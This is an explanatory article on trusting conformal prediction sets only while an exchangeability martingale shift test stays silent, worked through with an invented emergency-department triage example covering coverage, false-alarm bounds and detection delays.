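# Trusting a conformal calibration only while a shift test stays silent

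## What is being trusted, and what does the shift test check?

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that attach a set of possible answers to each output of a predictive model, so that the sets contain the true answer at a rate the user picks in advance. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their collaborators developed it from the late 1990s on. The promised rate holds however good the model is, but worse models get larger sets. The methods assume very little about the data, but they do require that new cases resemble the calibration cases, and deployed systems often break that condition. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, give the example of a hospital that replaces an imaging scanner. They add that the resulting drop in accuracy can go unnoticed for a long time, because labels usually arrive late or not at all.

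Since 2003 statisticians have also had conformal tests that look for such a change as cases arrive. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) recommends them for deciding whether a calibrated model has left the conditions on which its validity rested. An operator may also be tempted to infer from the absence of an alarm that the conditions still hold and the prediction sets are therefore still valid. Whether that inference is sound depends on what the sets guarantee and what the test measures, both of which have exact definitions.

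The numbers below come from an invented example. An emergency department runs a triage model that returns a set of possible diagnoses for each patient. The department has confirmed diagnoses for n = 99 past patients, none of whom were in the model's training data. It accepts a target miss rate of α = 0.10, where a miss is a set that omits the true diagnosis. Once the model is live, clinicians adjudicate (settle after the fact) the diagnoses of 40 patients a day.

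### How the sets come about

In practice, most people use split conformal prediction, a version of the method named for keeping the training data and the calibration data separate. It has four steps.

1. Train the model, then fix a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is larger the worse a candidate answer y fits the model's prediction for case x. For a classifier, a common choice is the model's probability for y with a minus sign in front.
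2. Compute the score of the true diagnosis for each of the n calibration patients.
3. Sort these n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number. In the example that is 100 × 0.9, so k = 90.
4. For a new patient, return every diagnosis whose score is at most q.

If q came out at −0.07, the department would list every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 7%.

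The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. Suppose that all orderings of the 100 patients, the new one and the other 99, are equally probable, and that no two scores tie. Then the score of the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 (the smallest) to 100. The set omits the true diagnosis exactly when that score exceeds the 90th smallest of the other 99. Its rank is then at least 91, which has probability 10/100. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove the general result that coverage is exactly k/(n + 1) without ties and at least 1 − α with them. With 99 patients, coverage without ties is exactly 90%. With 100, k would be 91 and coverage 91/101, a little over 90%. With eight or fewer, k would exceed n, so no finite threshold would work and the method would have to return every possible diagnosis.

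Statisticians call this guarantee marginal, meaning that it holds on average over the draws of both the calibration patients and the new patient. It does not ensure 90% coverage among patients over eighty, for example, or given the particular 99 calibration patients this department drew.

### Exchangeability and the two kinds of reference

The rank argument used only one property of the data, exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the cases does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Patients drawn at random from a ward list without replacement are too, even though those draws depend on one another. If patients arrive sicker as winter goes on, the cases are not exchangeable.

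The shift test starts from the same ranks. Number the deployed cases t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and compute the score of each case's true diagnosis once its label is in. The conformal p-value of case t is roughly the share of reference scores that are at least as large as its own:

p_t = (number of larger scores + θ_t × number of equal scores) / (n + t)

Both counts are taken over the n calibration scores and the first t deployed scores, including the current case's own score, and θ_t is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 7 of the 99 calibration scores exceed the first patient's score, the p-value is between 0.07 and 0.08. A small p-value means the model rated the true diagnosis as unlikely. For the first deployed patient, the p-value is below 0.10 exactly when the case is a miss. For later patients the two events nearly coincide, but they can differ because the set of scores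 used to compute the p-value grows while the threshold q stays fixed.

Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use this smoothed form (with scores that run in the opposite direction) and build their test on its main property: under exchangeability, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. This property holds for a growing reference, to which each new case is added after it is tested. But the growing reference can also make a lasting change harder to detect. If the patients change on the first day of deployment, then after ten days 400 of the 499 reference scores come from the new kind of patient, and the new kind has started to look normal. Vovk and colleagues saw this when they calibrated on white wines and then tested red ones. In one of their runs, the evidence of a change stopped growing partway through the red wines.

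A frozen reference, which ranks every new case against only the original 99 scores, avoids that contamination but loses the independence. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) works out how strong the dependence is. The 99 calibration scores leave 100 gaps where a new score can fall. The first new score falls into each gap with probability 1/100. The second falls into the same gap as the first with probability 2/101, and into any other with probability 1/101, because a hit suggests that the gap is wide. In general, with n calibration scores, a gap that has received N of the first t − 1 new scores receives the t-th with probability (1 + N)/(n + t).

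A test that ignores these numbers can go wrong over a long stream, even though they look small. If the 99 calibration patients were by chance slightly easier than average, every later patient ranks slightly too high, and a bettor can win steadily on that bias although nothing has changed. There are two known repairs. Kuang and Xia bet against the exact probabilities just given. Shaer and colleagues, whose method Liu and colleagues describe and refine, reduce the payoff of each bet to cover the estimation error of the frozen reference. With 99 calibration cases the reduction is large. A standard 95% band around the reference distribution then extends about 0.14 to either side, so a bettor would win nothing from a shift that moves the average p-value from 0.50 to 0.40.

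Some working systems make neither repair. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a monitor with a frozen reference of 500 scores. The paper states that the monitor's false-alarm limit is nominal, with no proof that it holds when one reference set is used repeatedly. In the paper's tests on streams without a shift, false alarms stayed at or below 1%, which is reassuring for streams of that length. The triage example uses the growing reference, for which the limit is proven.

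### From p-values to an alarm

Picture a bettor who starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each p-value appears, stakes it against the claim that the p-values are uniform. The bettor picks a nonnegative function f whose average over the interval from 0 to 1 is exactly 1, and when the p-value appears the wealth is multiplied by f(p). One of the simple bets that Vovk and colleagues use is f(p) = 1.5 − p, which pays when p-values are small. Five patients might go like this:

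| Case | p-value | Factor 1.5 − p | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 1.15 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 1.46 | 2.10 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 1.39 | 2.92 |

While the stream is exchangeable, the factor averages 1 regardless of what came before, so the expected wealth after the next case equals the current wealth. A process with this property is a martingale, and the bettor's wealth is called a test martingale. If the expected wealth can also fall, the process is a supermartingale, and everything below still holds.

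By Ville's inequality, a bettor who starts a fair game with wealth 1 and can never go into debt has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ, for any δ between 0 and 1. To see why when δ = 0.05, suppose the bettor stops on first reaching 20. Stopping does not make a fair game favourable, so the expected wealth at any later time is still at most 1. The wealth is at least 20 if the bettor has reached that level and is never negative otherwise, so 20 times the probability of reaching it cannot exceed 1. The alarm therefore sounds when the wealth reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for the triage department's false-alarm budget of δ = 0.05. Even if every p-value were practically zero, the bet in the table would need eight patients to raise the wealth from 1 to 20, since 1.5 to the seventh power is only about 17.

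Betting is worth the trouble because the budget covers the whole life of the monitor. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) calls it a trap to repeat a fixed-sample test over an unbounded stream, because the test will eventually raise a false alarm even if the model is perfectly stable. A department that ran an independent test at the 5% level every evening would have a better than even chance of a false alarm within two weeks.

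Real monitors rarely rely on one fixed bet. The Simple Jumper of Vovk and colleagues splits the initial wealth into three accounts, one for betting on small p-values, one for betting on large ones and one that is not bet. At each step it takes 1% from every account and divides the total equally among the three, so that no account is empty when its strategy becomes useful. MAPIE, an open-source Python library for conformal prediction, includes a version of it. The worked example in MAPIE's *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier* uses the triage department's settings, a level of 0.05 and a threshold of 20. On a stream of 1,680 cases without a shift, the jumper ended with a wealth of 0.000132 and a second betting method with 0.298, and the software reports both as "No rejection".

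Operators should keep to that careful wording. High wealth is evidence against exchangeability, but low wealth is not evidence for it, so the difference between 0.000132 and 0.298 does not mean that the first run was more exchangeable. In a typical quiet stream, wealth shrinks because the bettor keeps losing bets, and how fast it shrinks depends on how boldly the bettor plays. The expected wealth stays at 1 only because of a few lucky histories.

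### The gate

Under the safeguard, the department trusts the prediction set for case t if and only if the wealth stayed below 1/δ after each of cases 1 to t − 1.

Under this definition, the first patient always passes because there is no record yet. The decision about case t cannot use that case's label, because the score of the true diagnosis is unknown when the set goes out. After an alarm, the gate stays shut until somebody recalibrates. If the wealth reaches 20 on Tuesday and falls back to 3 by Thursday, the gate remains shut, even if the cause was a scanner fault that lasted a single day. The definition also assumes that each label arrives before the next set goes out. If a day's 40 labels arrive together in the evening, the gate uses the previous day's wealth, and a day's worth of sets can go out before an alarm stops them.

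### Any change, or only more misses?

The null hypothesis of the test above is that the whole stream is exchangeable, but a department may not care about every violation. Suppose the emergency room starts to see many more patients with simple complaints. Scores fall, p-values move towards 1, and a bettor who also bets on large p-values will eventually raise the alarm, even though the sets now omit the truth less often than before. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a warning system should ignore such benign shifts and respond only when some measure of risk has risen significantly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a similar test, which compares the average risk since deployment with the risk under nominal conditions.

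For prediction sets the natural risk is the miss rate, and a monitor that bets only on misses is easy to build. It multiplies its wealth by 1.9 after a miss and by 0.9 after a covered case. If misses occur 10% of the time, the average factor is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, and if they are rarer it is below 1, so Ville's inequality applies with the same alarm at 20. If cases 2 and 4 in the table are the misses, this second bettor's wealth runs 0.90, 1.71, 1.54, 2.92, 2.63. Case 5, with a p-value of 0.11, is a near miss, which the first bettor counts as evidence of a shift and the second counts as a covered case. The miss monitor can't detect scores that creep towards the threshold without crossing it, but it also never counts an influx of easy patients as evidence of harm.

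The two monitors also test different claims. The miss monitor's null hypothesis is that the threshold in use misses at most 10% of the time. Because the conformal guarantee is an average over calibration draws, an unlucky set of 99 calibration patients can make this hypothesis false even without a shift. An alarm from the miss monitor would then be correct, but one from the exchangeability test would be a false alarm.

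What the test detects also depends on the choice of score. Vovk and colleagues point out that scores built from prediction errors miss moderate changes in the inputs that the model handles well, which they accept because such changes don't require retraining. When they scored each wine only by its distance from the nearest training example, ignoring the quality ratings, the alarm came sooner than with any of the error-based scores they compared. That distance score is very sensitive to changes in the wine, but it doesn't measure whether the predictions have got worse.

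### Two ways for silence to mislead

Ville's inequality limits only the probability of a false alarm. It doesn't limit the probability of silence after a change, so a weak test can stay silent when the calibration no longer holds. Part of the weakness is that the test takes time to react. In MAPIE's example with a subtle shift, the data change after case 1,080 and the jumper's wealth first passes 20 at case 1,272, so a gate would have accepted about 190 prediction sets from the changed stream.

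Waiting for more data does not help the test detect every shift. Kuang and Xia show that a bet that is linear in the p-value, like the one in the table, gets no signal from a shift that spreads the scores out symmetrically. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve whose standard deviation doubles while its centre stays the same, and the reference is large enough to stand in for the old distribution. The miss rate rises from 10% to about 26%. The average p-value is still exactly one half, so the bettor's game is still fair. Ville's inequality therefore still limits the probability that this test ever raises the alarm to 5%, even though the department now needs the alarm.

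The inference has another fault that even a sensitive test would not fix, because passing the test is a form of selection. The 90% guarantee is an average over every calibration set the department could have drawn and every run of patients that could have followed, but only some of those combinations pass the test. Which ones pass depends partly on the same 99 scores that set the threshold, because the test ranks each new patient against a reference that includes those scores. If a department's calibration patients happened to be unusually easy, its threshold is too low. The department will also tend to see small p-values in its first weeks, which move a bettor who backs small p-values closer to 20. The calibrations that pass are therefore not a random sample of all calibrations, and the 90% rate need not hold among them.

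## If nothing has changed, does coverage hold while the test is silent?

Suppose the emergency department's patients never change, so the stream is exchangeable and every alarm is false. The gate can then affect coverage only by selecting which histories to keep. Whether those histories still have a 10% miss rate depends on where the threshold comes from and what data the gate uses. The rate stays at exactly 10% in the cleanest design and can change in others. If the test's false-alarm rate is at most 5%, though, the miss rate cannot exceed about 10.5%.

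### A growing reference

In the simplest design, the prediction sets and the test use the same reference, which grows with each case. For each new patient, the department returns every diagnosis whose smoothed p-value against that reference is above 0.10. The score threshold therefore changes slightly after each case, unlike the fixed q in the triage example. The set for case t misses the true diagnosis exactly when p_t ≤ 0.10.

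The earlier p-values don't help to predict that event. Farran shows by counting orderings that the newest score's rank is uniform. If t scores have no ties, their t! orderings are equally likely, and (t − 1)! of them put the newest score at any given rank, so each rank has probability 1/t. A similar count shows that this rank is independent of how the earlier scores are ordered. For any ordering of the first t − 1 scores, the newest score can go in t places, and each gives one of the t! equally likely orderings, so its rank is still uniform. The earlier p-values depend only on the earlier ordering and on the random numbers that break ties, so they are independent of p_t. Vovk and colleagues state the full theorem, including ties, for any exchangeable sequence.

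The p-values of cases 1 to t − 1 decide whether the test is silent before case t. Hence

P(miss in case t | silence before t) = P(p_t ≤ α) = α.

The derivation doesn't depend on the betting strategy, so it holds whether the strategy is good or bad and whether the wealth is 19.9 or 0.001. It also holds after an alarm. If nothing has changed, the sets that the shut gate withholds would also have missed 10% of the time. On a stream without a shift, then, the gate withholds some usable sets from the department and provides no benefit.

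Independence also lets an operator simulate the wealth when nothing has changed. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) points out that if the betting rule uses only past p-values, the wealth has the same distribution on every exchangeable stream, so the operator can simulate it from uniform random numbers. The department could use this to estimate how often its own monitor would raise a false alarm in, say, 5,000 cases, whereas Ville's inequality gives only an upper limit.

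### A gate that looks at the scores themselves

The p-values are independent of one another but not of the raw scores, so the result does not hold for a gate that uses the raw scores.

Suppose the head of the department approves a calibration only if the prediction sets look usefully short, and this rule lets through the half of all possible calibrations with the lowest thresholds. A low threshold gives shorter sets but more misses. The calibration-conditional miss rate is the miss rate of the threshold in use, given the calibration patients drawn. For independent cases it follows a beta distribution, a fact used in *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain, 2023). With 99 calibration patients, its mean is 10% and its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points. Among the approved half of calibrations, the average is about 12.4%. The first approved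 set therefore misses more often than promised, even though the patient population is the same and no test has failed.

The martingale has the same weakness. In one example, *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) stops a conformal martingale the first time the data show five zeros in a row. Over repeated runs, the wealth at that point was often above 1. The game is fair if the decision to stop uses only the p-values, but not if it also uses the data. Clinicians who shut the gate because recent cases look odd, or reopen it after inspecting the scores, therefore can't rely on the exact 10%.

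### A frozen reference

With a frozen reference, such as the one behind the department's fixed threshold q, each p-value is still uniform on its own. But Ville's inequality requires the bettor's factor to average 1 given everything the bettor has already seen. Uniformity alone doesn't guarantee this, because the p-values share one calibration set and the bettor can learn about that set from earlier p-values.

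The miss monitor illustrates the problem. It multiplies its wealth by 1.9 after a miss and by 0.9 after a covered case. The first patient is a miss with probability 10/100. If that patient was a miss, the second is a miss with probability 11/101, or 10.9%, because the first miss makes it likelier that q is too low. The second bet then multiplies the wealth by 1.009 on average. In the long run, the wealth grows if the calibration-conditional miss rate is above about 14.1%. Nearly one in ten draws of 99 calibration patients produces a threshold with such a miss rate, and given enough cases, every department with one of these thresholds will get an alarm. The lifetime probability of an alarm without any shift is therefore above 9%, although the budget was 5%.

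Monitoring more cases does not make up for a small calibration set. Gazin and colleagues give the extreme case of a single calibration score. If m new cases arrive, the number that rank above that score is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m, however large m is. If the p-values were independent and uniform, the share of new cases above the score would settle near one half as m grows.

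This problem may not show up in simulations. In one of its false-alarm evaluations, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* draws its no-shift streams with replacement from the same 500 scores that serve as the frozen reference, so the streams match the reference by construction. The evaluation therefore could not have revealed the false alarms that arise when 500 reference scores differ by chance from their population. The paper notes that it did not use independent prompts there.

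### The exact law of the next rank

The dependence has a simple exact form, which follows from the counting argument above. After m deployed cases there are n + m scores in a line, and the next score is equally likely to land in any of the n + m + 1 places below, between or above them. Now keep only the n calibration scores as dividers. They cut the line into n + 1 gaps, and the deployed scores cut those gaps further. A gap that already holds N_j deployed scores contains N_j + 1 of the places, so

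P(next score falls in gap j | past ranks) = (1 + N_j) / (n + 1 + m).

This is the formula quoted earlier, with m in place of t − 1. Gazin and colleagues describe the same law as a Pólya urn. The urn starts with n + 1 balls, each a different colour, and each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. They show that exchangeability is enough for the law to hold. Kuang and Xia derive it for independent cases by Bayesian updating on the gap widths, starting from a uniform prior over all possible divisions.

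Because only the order of the scores matters, the distribution is the same for every data source without ties. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) notes that this makes the frozen p-values easy to simulate. An operator whose frozen monitor lacks a proof could simulate them to estimate the monitor's false-alarm rate over a fixed number of cases.

For misses, the law needs only two groups of gaps. The department's threshold is the 90th smallest of 99 scores, which leaves 10 gaps above it and 90 below. The 10 upper gaps, together with the past misses that have landed in them, contain 10 + (past misses) of the 100 + m places. Hence

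P(next case is a miss | past misses) = (10 + past misses) / (100 + m).

After 100 deployed cases, the calibration set and the deployment record carry equal weight:

| Misses in 100 cases | Probability that the next case is a miss | Wealth of the miss monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.075 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 18 | 0.14 | 18.4 |

In the last row, the wealth is just short of 20. If it never reached 20 earlier, the gate is still open, and the next patient's set has a 14% chance of omitting the true diagnosis. Even without any shift, a record like this, with 18 or more misses in 100 cases, has a probability of about 5% under the rank law, compared with about 1% if misses were independent events with probability 10%.

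### Betting against that law

Kuang and Xia turn the law into a valid test, the predictive rank martingale. Before each case, the bettor uses only past ranks to assign each gap j a probability b_j, with the probabilities adding up to 1. If the score lands in gap j, the wealth is multiplied by b_j/π_j, where π_j is the exact probability from the rank law. Given the past ranks, the average factor is the sum of π_j × b_j/π_j, which equals the sum of the b_j, or 1. Each bet is therefore fair, so Ville's inequality applies and the false-alarm probability stays within its budget for any calibration size and any length of stream.

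The same repair works for the miss monitor. Its factors of 1.9 and 0.9 come from betting on a miss rate of 19% against a supposed 10%, since 0.19/0.10 = 1.9 and 0.81/0.90 = 0.9. A repaired monitor replaces the supposed 10% with the exact probability of a miss given the earlier cases. After 18 misses in 100 cases, that probability is 14%, so the factor is 0.19/0.14 = 1.36 for another miss and 0.81/0.86 = 0.94 for a covered case. The factor for a miss is smaller than before because the earlier misses had already made another one more probable.

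In practice, Kuang and Xia fix a function of the rank in advance, subtract its exact expected value under the rank law, and bet an adjustable amount on the remainder, instead of spreading bets over hundreds of gaps. The function might be the rank's signed distance from the middle, which suits scores that drift in one direction, or its absolute distance, which suits scores that spread out. The subtraction keeps the bet fair for any function chosen beforehand, and an average of several such wealth processes is also fair. In the paper's simulations of 10,000 streams of 20,000 normally distributed cases, the false-alarm rates stayed within 5%.

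The alternative repair, in which Shaer and colleagues reduce the payoffs to cover estimation error, gives a different kind of guarantee. With the settings in their synthetic experiments, the false-alarm probability is guaranteed to be at most 5% for at least 90% of calibration draws, with no limit for the rest. Kuang and Xia calculate that the overall limit is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1, or 14.5%. In their simulations on continuous normal data, the false-alarm rate of this penalised test stayed below 5%, but the test failed when scores tied. On coin-flip data without a shift, with 1,000 calibration cases and 200 new ones, the released code raised an alarm in all 5,000 runs, while a predictive rank martingale did so in 3.4%. Ties are a realistic worry for a triage model that reports its probabilities in whole percentages, so random tie-breaking matters in practice.

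The false-alarm budget of a predictive rank martingale is an average over calibration draws, and some departments would prefer a limit that holds for the 99 patients they actually have. Kuang and Xia prove that if such a limit must hold for every possible distribution, a test that meets it can never have more than a 5% chance of raising the alarm, even after a drastic change.

### Which way silence moves the miss rate

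With a fixed threshold, the monitor's silence changes the probability that the next case is a miss. If the monitor bets on misses, silence slightly lowers that probability. Suppose patients are independent, and let r be the calibration-conditional miss rate. Turning a covered case into a miss can only raise the wealth of the monitor with factors 1.9 and 0.9, so a higher r makes silence less likely. Bad thresholds are therefore underrepresented among the departments whose monitor is silent. The average r among those departments, which is the probability that their next case is a miss, is below 10%.

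The effect is small. Suppose the department checks this monitor only once, after 100 cases, when 19 misses would bring the wealth to 20. Without a shift, 19 or more misses occur about 3.5% of the time, and in those histories the next case has an average miss probability of about 15%. Excluding those histories lowers the miss rate from 10% to about 9.8%. Checking after every case excludes a few more histories.

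This partly answers the worry that passing the test is a form of selection. A test that bets on misses or on small p-values tends to reject calibrations whose threshold is too low. One that bets on large p-values alarms mostly in departments whose threshold is too high and whose sets rarely miss, so the departments where it stays silent have a miss rate slightly above 10%. Monitors that bet in both directions, such as the Simple Jumper, reject some calibrations of each kind, and whether this raises or lowers the miss rate among the rest depends on which bets win more often.

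### A bound for any gate

However the selection works, it can't do much damage as long as it is rare. A miss during silence is at most as probable as a miss overall, which has probability at most α. Silence has probability at least 1 − δ. Dividing one by the other gives

P(miss | silence) = P(miss and silence) / P(silence) ≤ α / (1 − δ).

For the triage department this bound is 0.10/0.95, or about 10.5%. The proof requires only the ordinary coverage guarantee and a true limit on the probability that the gate has shut, with no assumptions about independence, the kind of reference or the information the gate uses. Equality would require a perverse test whose false alarms all fall on histories in which the next set would have contained the true diagnosis. With a false-alarm limit of 14.5%, as in the synthetic experiments of Shaer and colleagues, the bound is 11.7%. For the department head who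 rejects half of all calibrations, the bound is 20%, while the actual miss rate is about 12.4%.

The bound is useless for a detector that is certain to raise an alarm eventually, as some popular detectors are. Vovk and colleagues observe that a test martingale may take a long time to recover after a late change, because its wealth shrinks while nothing is changing. Two older procedures avoid this by comparing the current wealth with its earlier values. CUSUM raises an alarm when the wealth reaches c times its lowest earlier value, and the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure raises one when the sum of the ratios of the current wealth to all earlier values reaches c. Both guarantee an average wait of at least c cases before a false alarm, but neither limits the probability of ever raising one.

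A proof step in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) shows why the test must eventually raise an alarm even if nothing has changed. Suppose the bettor favors large p-values by multiplying the wealth by 0.5 + p at each step. Every p-value above 0.75 then raises the wealth by at least a quarter. For c = 10,000, a run of 42 such values forces a CUSUM alarm, however low the wealth was when the run began. Such a run is extremely improbable in any given week, but an endless stream of independent uniform p-values is certain to contain one.

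The bound on the miss rate given silence weakens gradually as cases accumulate. Without a shift, the expected value of the Shiryaev–Roberts sum after t cases is exactly t, so the probability of an alarm within t cases is at most t/c. With c = 10,000, this gives δ = 5% and a bound of 10.5% after 500 cases. The bound rises to 20% after 5,000 cases. After 9,000 cases, or 225 days at 40 patients a day, it reaches 100% and no longer limits the miss rate. However, if the department uses the growing reference for both the sets and the test, and the gate uses only past p-values, the miss rate given silence is still exactly 10% on day 225, because that result does not depend on the probability of silence.

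### The case that sets off the alarm

Even in the cleanest design, the nominal rate does not apply to the case that triggers the alarm, because picking out that case afterwards means selecting it by its own p-value. The department issues that patient's prediction set while the gate is still open, since the alarm comes only once the diagnosis is in.

If the bettor uses the factor 1.5 − p and has a wealth of 14, only a p-value of at most 0.071 lifts the wealth to 20, so the case that triggers the alarm is certainly a miss. From a wealth of 19, any p-value up to 0.447 is enough, and the chance that the case is a miss is 0.10/0.447, or 22%. This chance is always at least 20%, twice the target, because the wealth before the alarm is always below 20. With the plain miss monitor, this chance is 100%, because a covered case always lowers the wealth.

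The harm to patients is limited, because without a shift the test has at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm. The next patient's chance of a miss is again exactly 10%, although the gate has now shut. But the alarm case matters for the department's records. The 10% miss rate is conditional on silence before case t, so it includes histories in which case t itself triggers the alarm. An auditor who counts only cases after which the test was still silent leaves out the alarm case, which is more likely than the others to be a miss, and so reports a miss rate that is too low.

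## If something has changed, how long can the test stay silent?

Suppose the department's patients change, and its sets start to omit the true diagnosis more than 10% of the time. Every set issued between the change and the alarm still passes the gate. A short calculation gives the typical length of that period for the miss monitor.

### The evidence in one label

Assume that the threshold misses exactly 10% of the time before the shift and with probability p afterwards. A bettor who knows p does best by multiplying the wealth by p/0.10 after a miss and by (1 − p)/0.90 after a covered case. For p = 20% these factors are 2 and 0.89. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add up, and the average gain in log-wealth per label is

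KL = p × ln(p / 0.10) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / 0.90).

After a change, the logarithm of the test's wealth grows per label by about the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and the old distribution of misses, which measures how quickly data from one can be told apart from data from the other. The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 1/δ, so the delay is roughly ln(1/δ)/KL labels. With δ = 0.05, the numerator is 3.0.

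| Miss rate after the shift | Gain in log-wealth per label | Labels until the alarm | Days at 40 labels a day | Extra misses by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0444 | 67 | 1.7 | 7 |
| 15% | 0.0122 | 245 | 6 | 12 |
| 12% | 0.0021 | 1,425 | 36 | 28 |

The smallest shift causes the most extra misses before the alarm. For small shifts, the divergence grows with the square of the excess, so halving the excess makes the delay about four times as long and roughly doubles the number of extra misses. The last column counts only patients whose diagnoses the clinicians adjudicate. If those 40 are a random fifth of the 200 patients who come in each day, the extra misses among all patients are about 34, 61 and 142.

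Cutting the false-alarm budget δ from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the wealth needed to trigger an alarm from 20 to 200 but lengthens each delay by only 77%.

A better betting strategy can't shorten the delays in the table by much. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) proves a lower bound of the same form. As the false-alarm budget δ shrinks towards zero, no test that stays within it can have a delay shorter than about ln(1/δ) divided by the smallest divergence between the new distribution and any distribution the null hypothesis allows. Here the null hypothesis allows miss rates up to 10%, so the closest allowed distribution is the one with a miss rate of exactly 10%.

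Real bettors do worse, because they don't know p. The department's monitor uses factors of 1.9 and 0.9, the best pair for a miss rate of 19%. After a rise to 20% it needs 68 labels, almost as few as if it knew p. After a rise to 15% it needs about 445, compared with 245 if it knew p. After a rise to 12% its log-wealth falls on average, because these factors break even at a miss rate of 14.1%. Starting from a wealth of 1, it then has less than a one-in-four chance of ever raising the alarm.

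### What a simulation found

An adaptive bettor, who sets each stake based on the misses so far, avoids the worst of this. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) uses one to monitor a question-answering service whose language model draws on documents stored at several sites. In the paper's simulations, the adaptive bettor detected 34% of small excesses and 99% of large ones, compared with 5% and 98% for the best fixed stake tried.

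Their main power simulation shows how far practice can fall short of the formula. The monitor tolerated a miss rate of 15.5%, the shift came after 2,000 labels, and each of the 500 streams then ran for another 6,000. When the miss rate rose two percentage points above the tolerated level, only 31% of the streams raised an alarm before they ended. The median delay of 5,076 labels can only refer to those streams. When the rate rose four points above the tolerated level, nearly every stream raised an alarm, with a median delay of 3,047 labels. At fifteen points above that level, the median delay was 687 labels.

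By the formula, a bettor who knew the new miss rate would need about 2,030 labels if that rate were two percentage points above the tolerated level, and 42 if it were fifteen points above. Slow learning of the new rate probably explains much of the gap. If the miss rate was at the tolerated 15.5% for the first 2,000 labels and 30.5% after that, the average over the whole record is only 19.3% by label 2,687, so a bettor who relies on that average keeps staking too little. In a related experiment, Dubey and Huo divided the initial wealth equally among five bettors, four of whom gradually forget old outcomes at different speeds. In the hardest condition, detection among streams with no earlier alarm rose from 63% to 79%.

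The monitor tolerates a 15.5% miss rate because it compares misses with a certified upper bound on that rate, which is above the 10% target. A rise from 10% to 15% therefore doesn't violate its null hypothesis. Silence is the correct result, even though five more patients in every hundred would get a list without their diagnosis.

### Wealth lost while nothing was happening

The table assumes that the wealth is 1 when the shift occurs, but after a long quiet period it is usually far lower. With the factors for a 20% miss rate, each label before the shift lowers log-wealth by 0.0367 on average. After 500 labels, which take less than two weeks at 40 a day, the wealth is typically around one hundred-millionth. If the miss rate then doubles, log-wealth has to recover the lost 18.3 before it can rise by the usual 3.0. At 0.0444 per label, this takes about 480 labels instead of 67, or twelve days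 instead of two.

With a fixed bet, the delay in detecting a change grows in proportion to the quiet period before it. Liu and colleagues prove this for the bets with reduced payoffs that they study. The Simple Jumper also loses wealth during a quiet period, but less than a fixed bet does. It ends MAPIE's quiet stream with a wealth of 0.000132, so its log-wealth must rise by 11.9 for its wealth to reach 20, four times the rise it needed on the first day.

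Resetting the wealth to 1 every so often would solve the problem, but each reset would add another chance of a false alarm. Liu and colleagues instead divide the initial wealth among bettors who start at different times and hold cash until then. A bettor who starts just after the shift has lost nothing and only has to make up for a small initial share. The share of the bettor who starts at case s shrinks slowly, roughly as 1/(s × (ln s)²).

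The department could divide the wealth of its miss monitor in the same way, with each bettor using the factors for a 20% miss rate. The bettor who starts right after 500 quiet labels would then begin with about 0.000036 and need about 300 labels to bring the wealth to 20. After 4,000 quiet labels, it would take about 360 labels, compared with about 3,370 for the single fixed bet. However, an immediate shift would be harder to detect, because the bettor who starts on the first day would have only part of the wealth.

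The measured delays follow the same pattern. In one simulation, scores were drawn from a bell curve whose mean rose by one standard deviation. The earlier method of Shaer and colleagues had a median delay of 24 cases when the shift came immediately and 216 when it came after 4,000 cases with no shift. In another test, photographs became corrupted after 8,000 clean images. The earlier method took a median of 245 images to detect the change and the new method took 51, both with 1,000 reference images.

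Liu and colleagues prove that under a lifetime limit on false alarms, the worst-case detection delay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the time before the shift, even for a detector that knows the distributions before and after it. The fixed limit has to be divided among all possible shift dates, which leaves little for any particular late one.

### A reference that absorbs the shift

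A growing reference delays detection in another way, because new cases gradually change what counts as normal. In the repaired miss monitor of the previous section, the null probability of a miss after m cases is (10 + past misses)/(100 + m), which starts at 10%. If the true miss rate rises to 20%, the null probability drifts towards 20% too, and a bet on a 20% miss rate then wins almost nothing.

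The gain per label therefore shrinks quickly. Suppose the shift comes on the first day and the bettor even knows the new miss rate. After a rise to 20%, the expected log-wealth reaches the required 3.0 after about 200 labels instead of 67. After 1,000 labels, it is about 1.9 for a rise to 15% and about 1.0 for a rise to 12%. From then on, each tenfold increase in labels adds only about 1.2. For a rise to 15%, the expected log-wealth reaches 3.0 only after more than 8,000 labels, or over six months, although some departments would get an alarm much sooner by chance.

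Part of this delay comes from keeping the test valid. Ninety-nine calibration patients determine the miss rate only to within a few percentage points, so a record with 15% misses may come from a shift or from an unlucky calibration. A monitor that uses a fixed miss rate of 10% detects the rise much sooner, but as the previous section showed, it also raises too many false alarms. Betting on the full ranks can help if the shift moves the whole distribution of scores and not just the share above the threshold.

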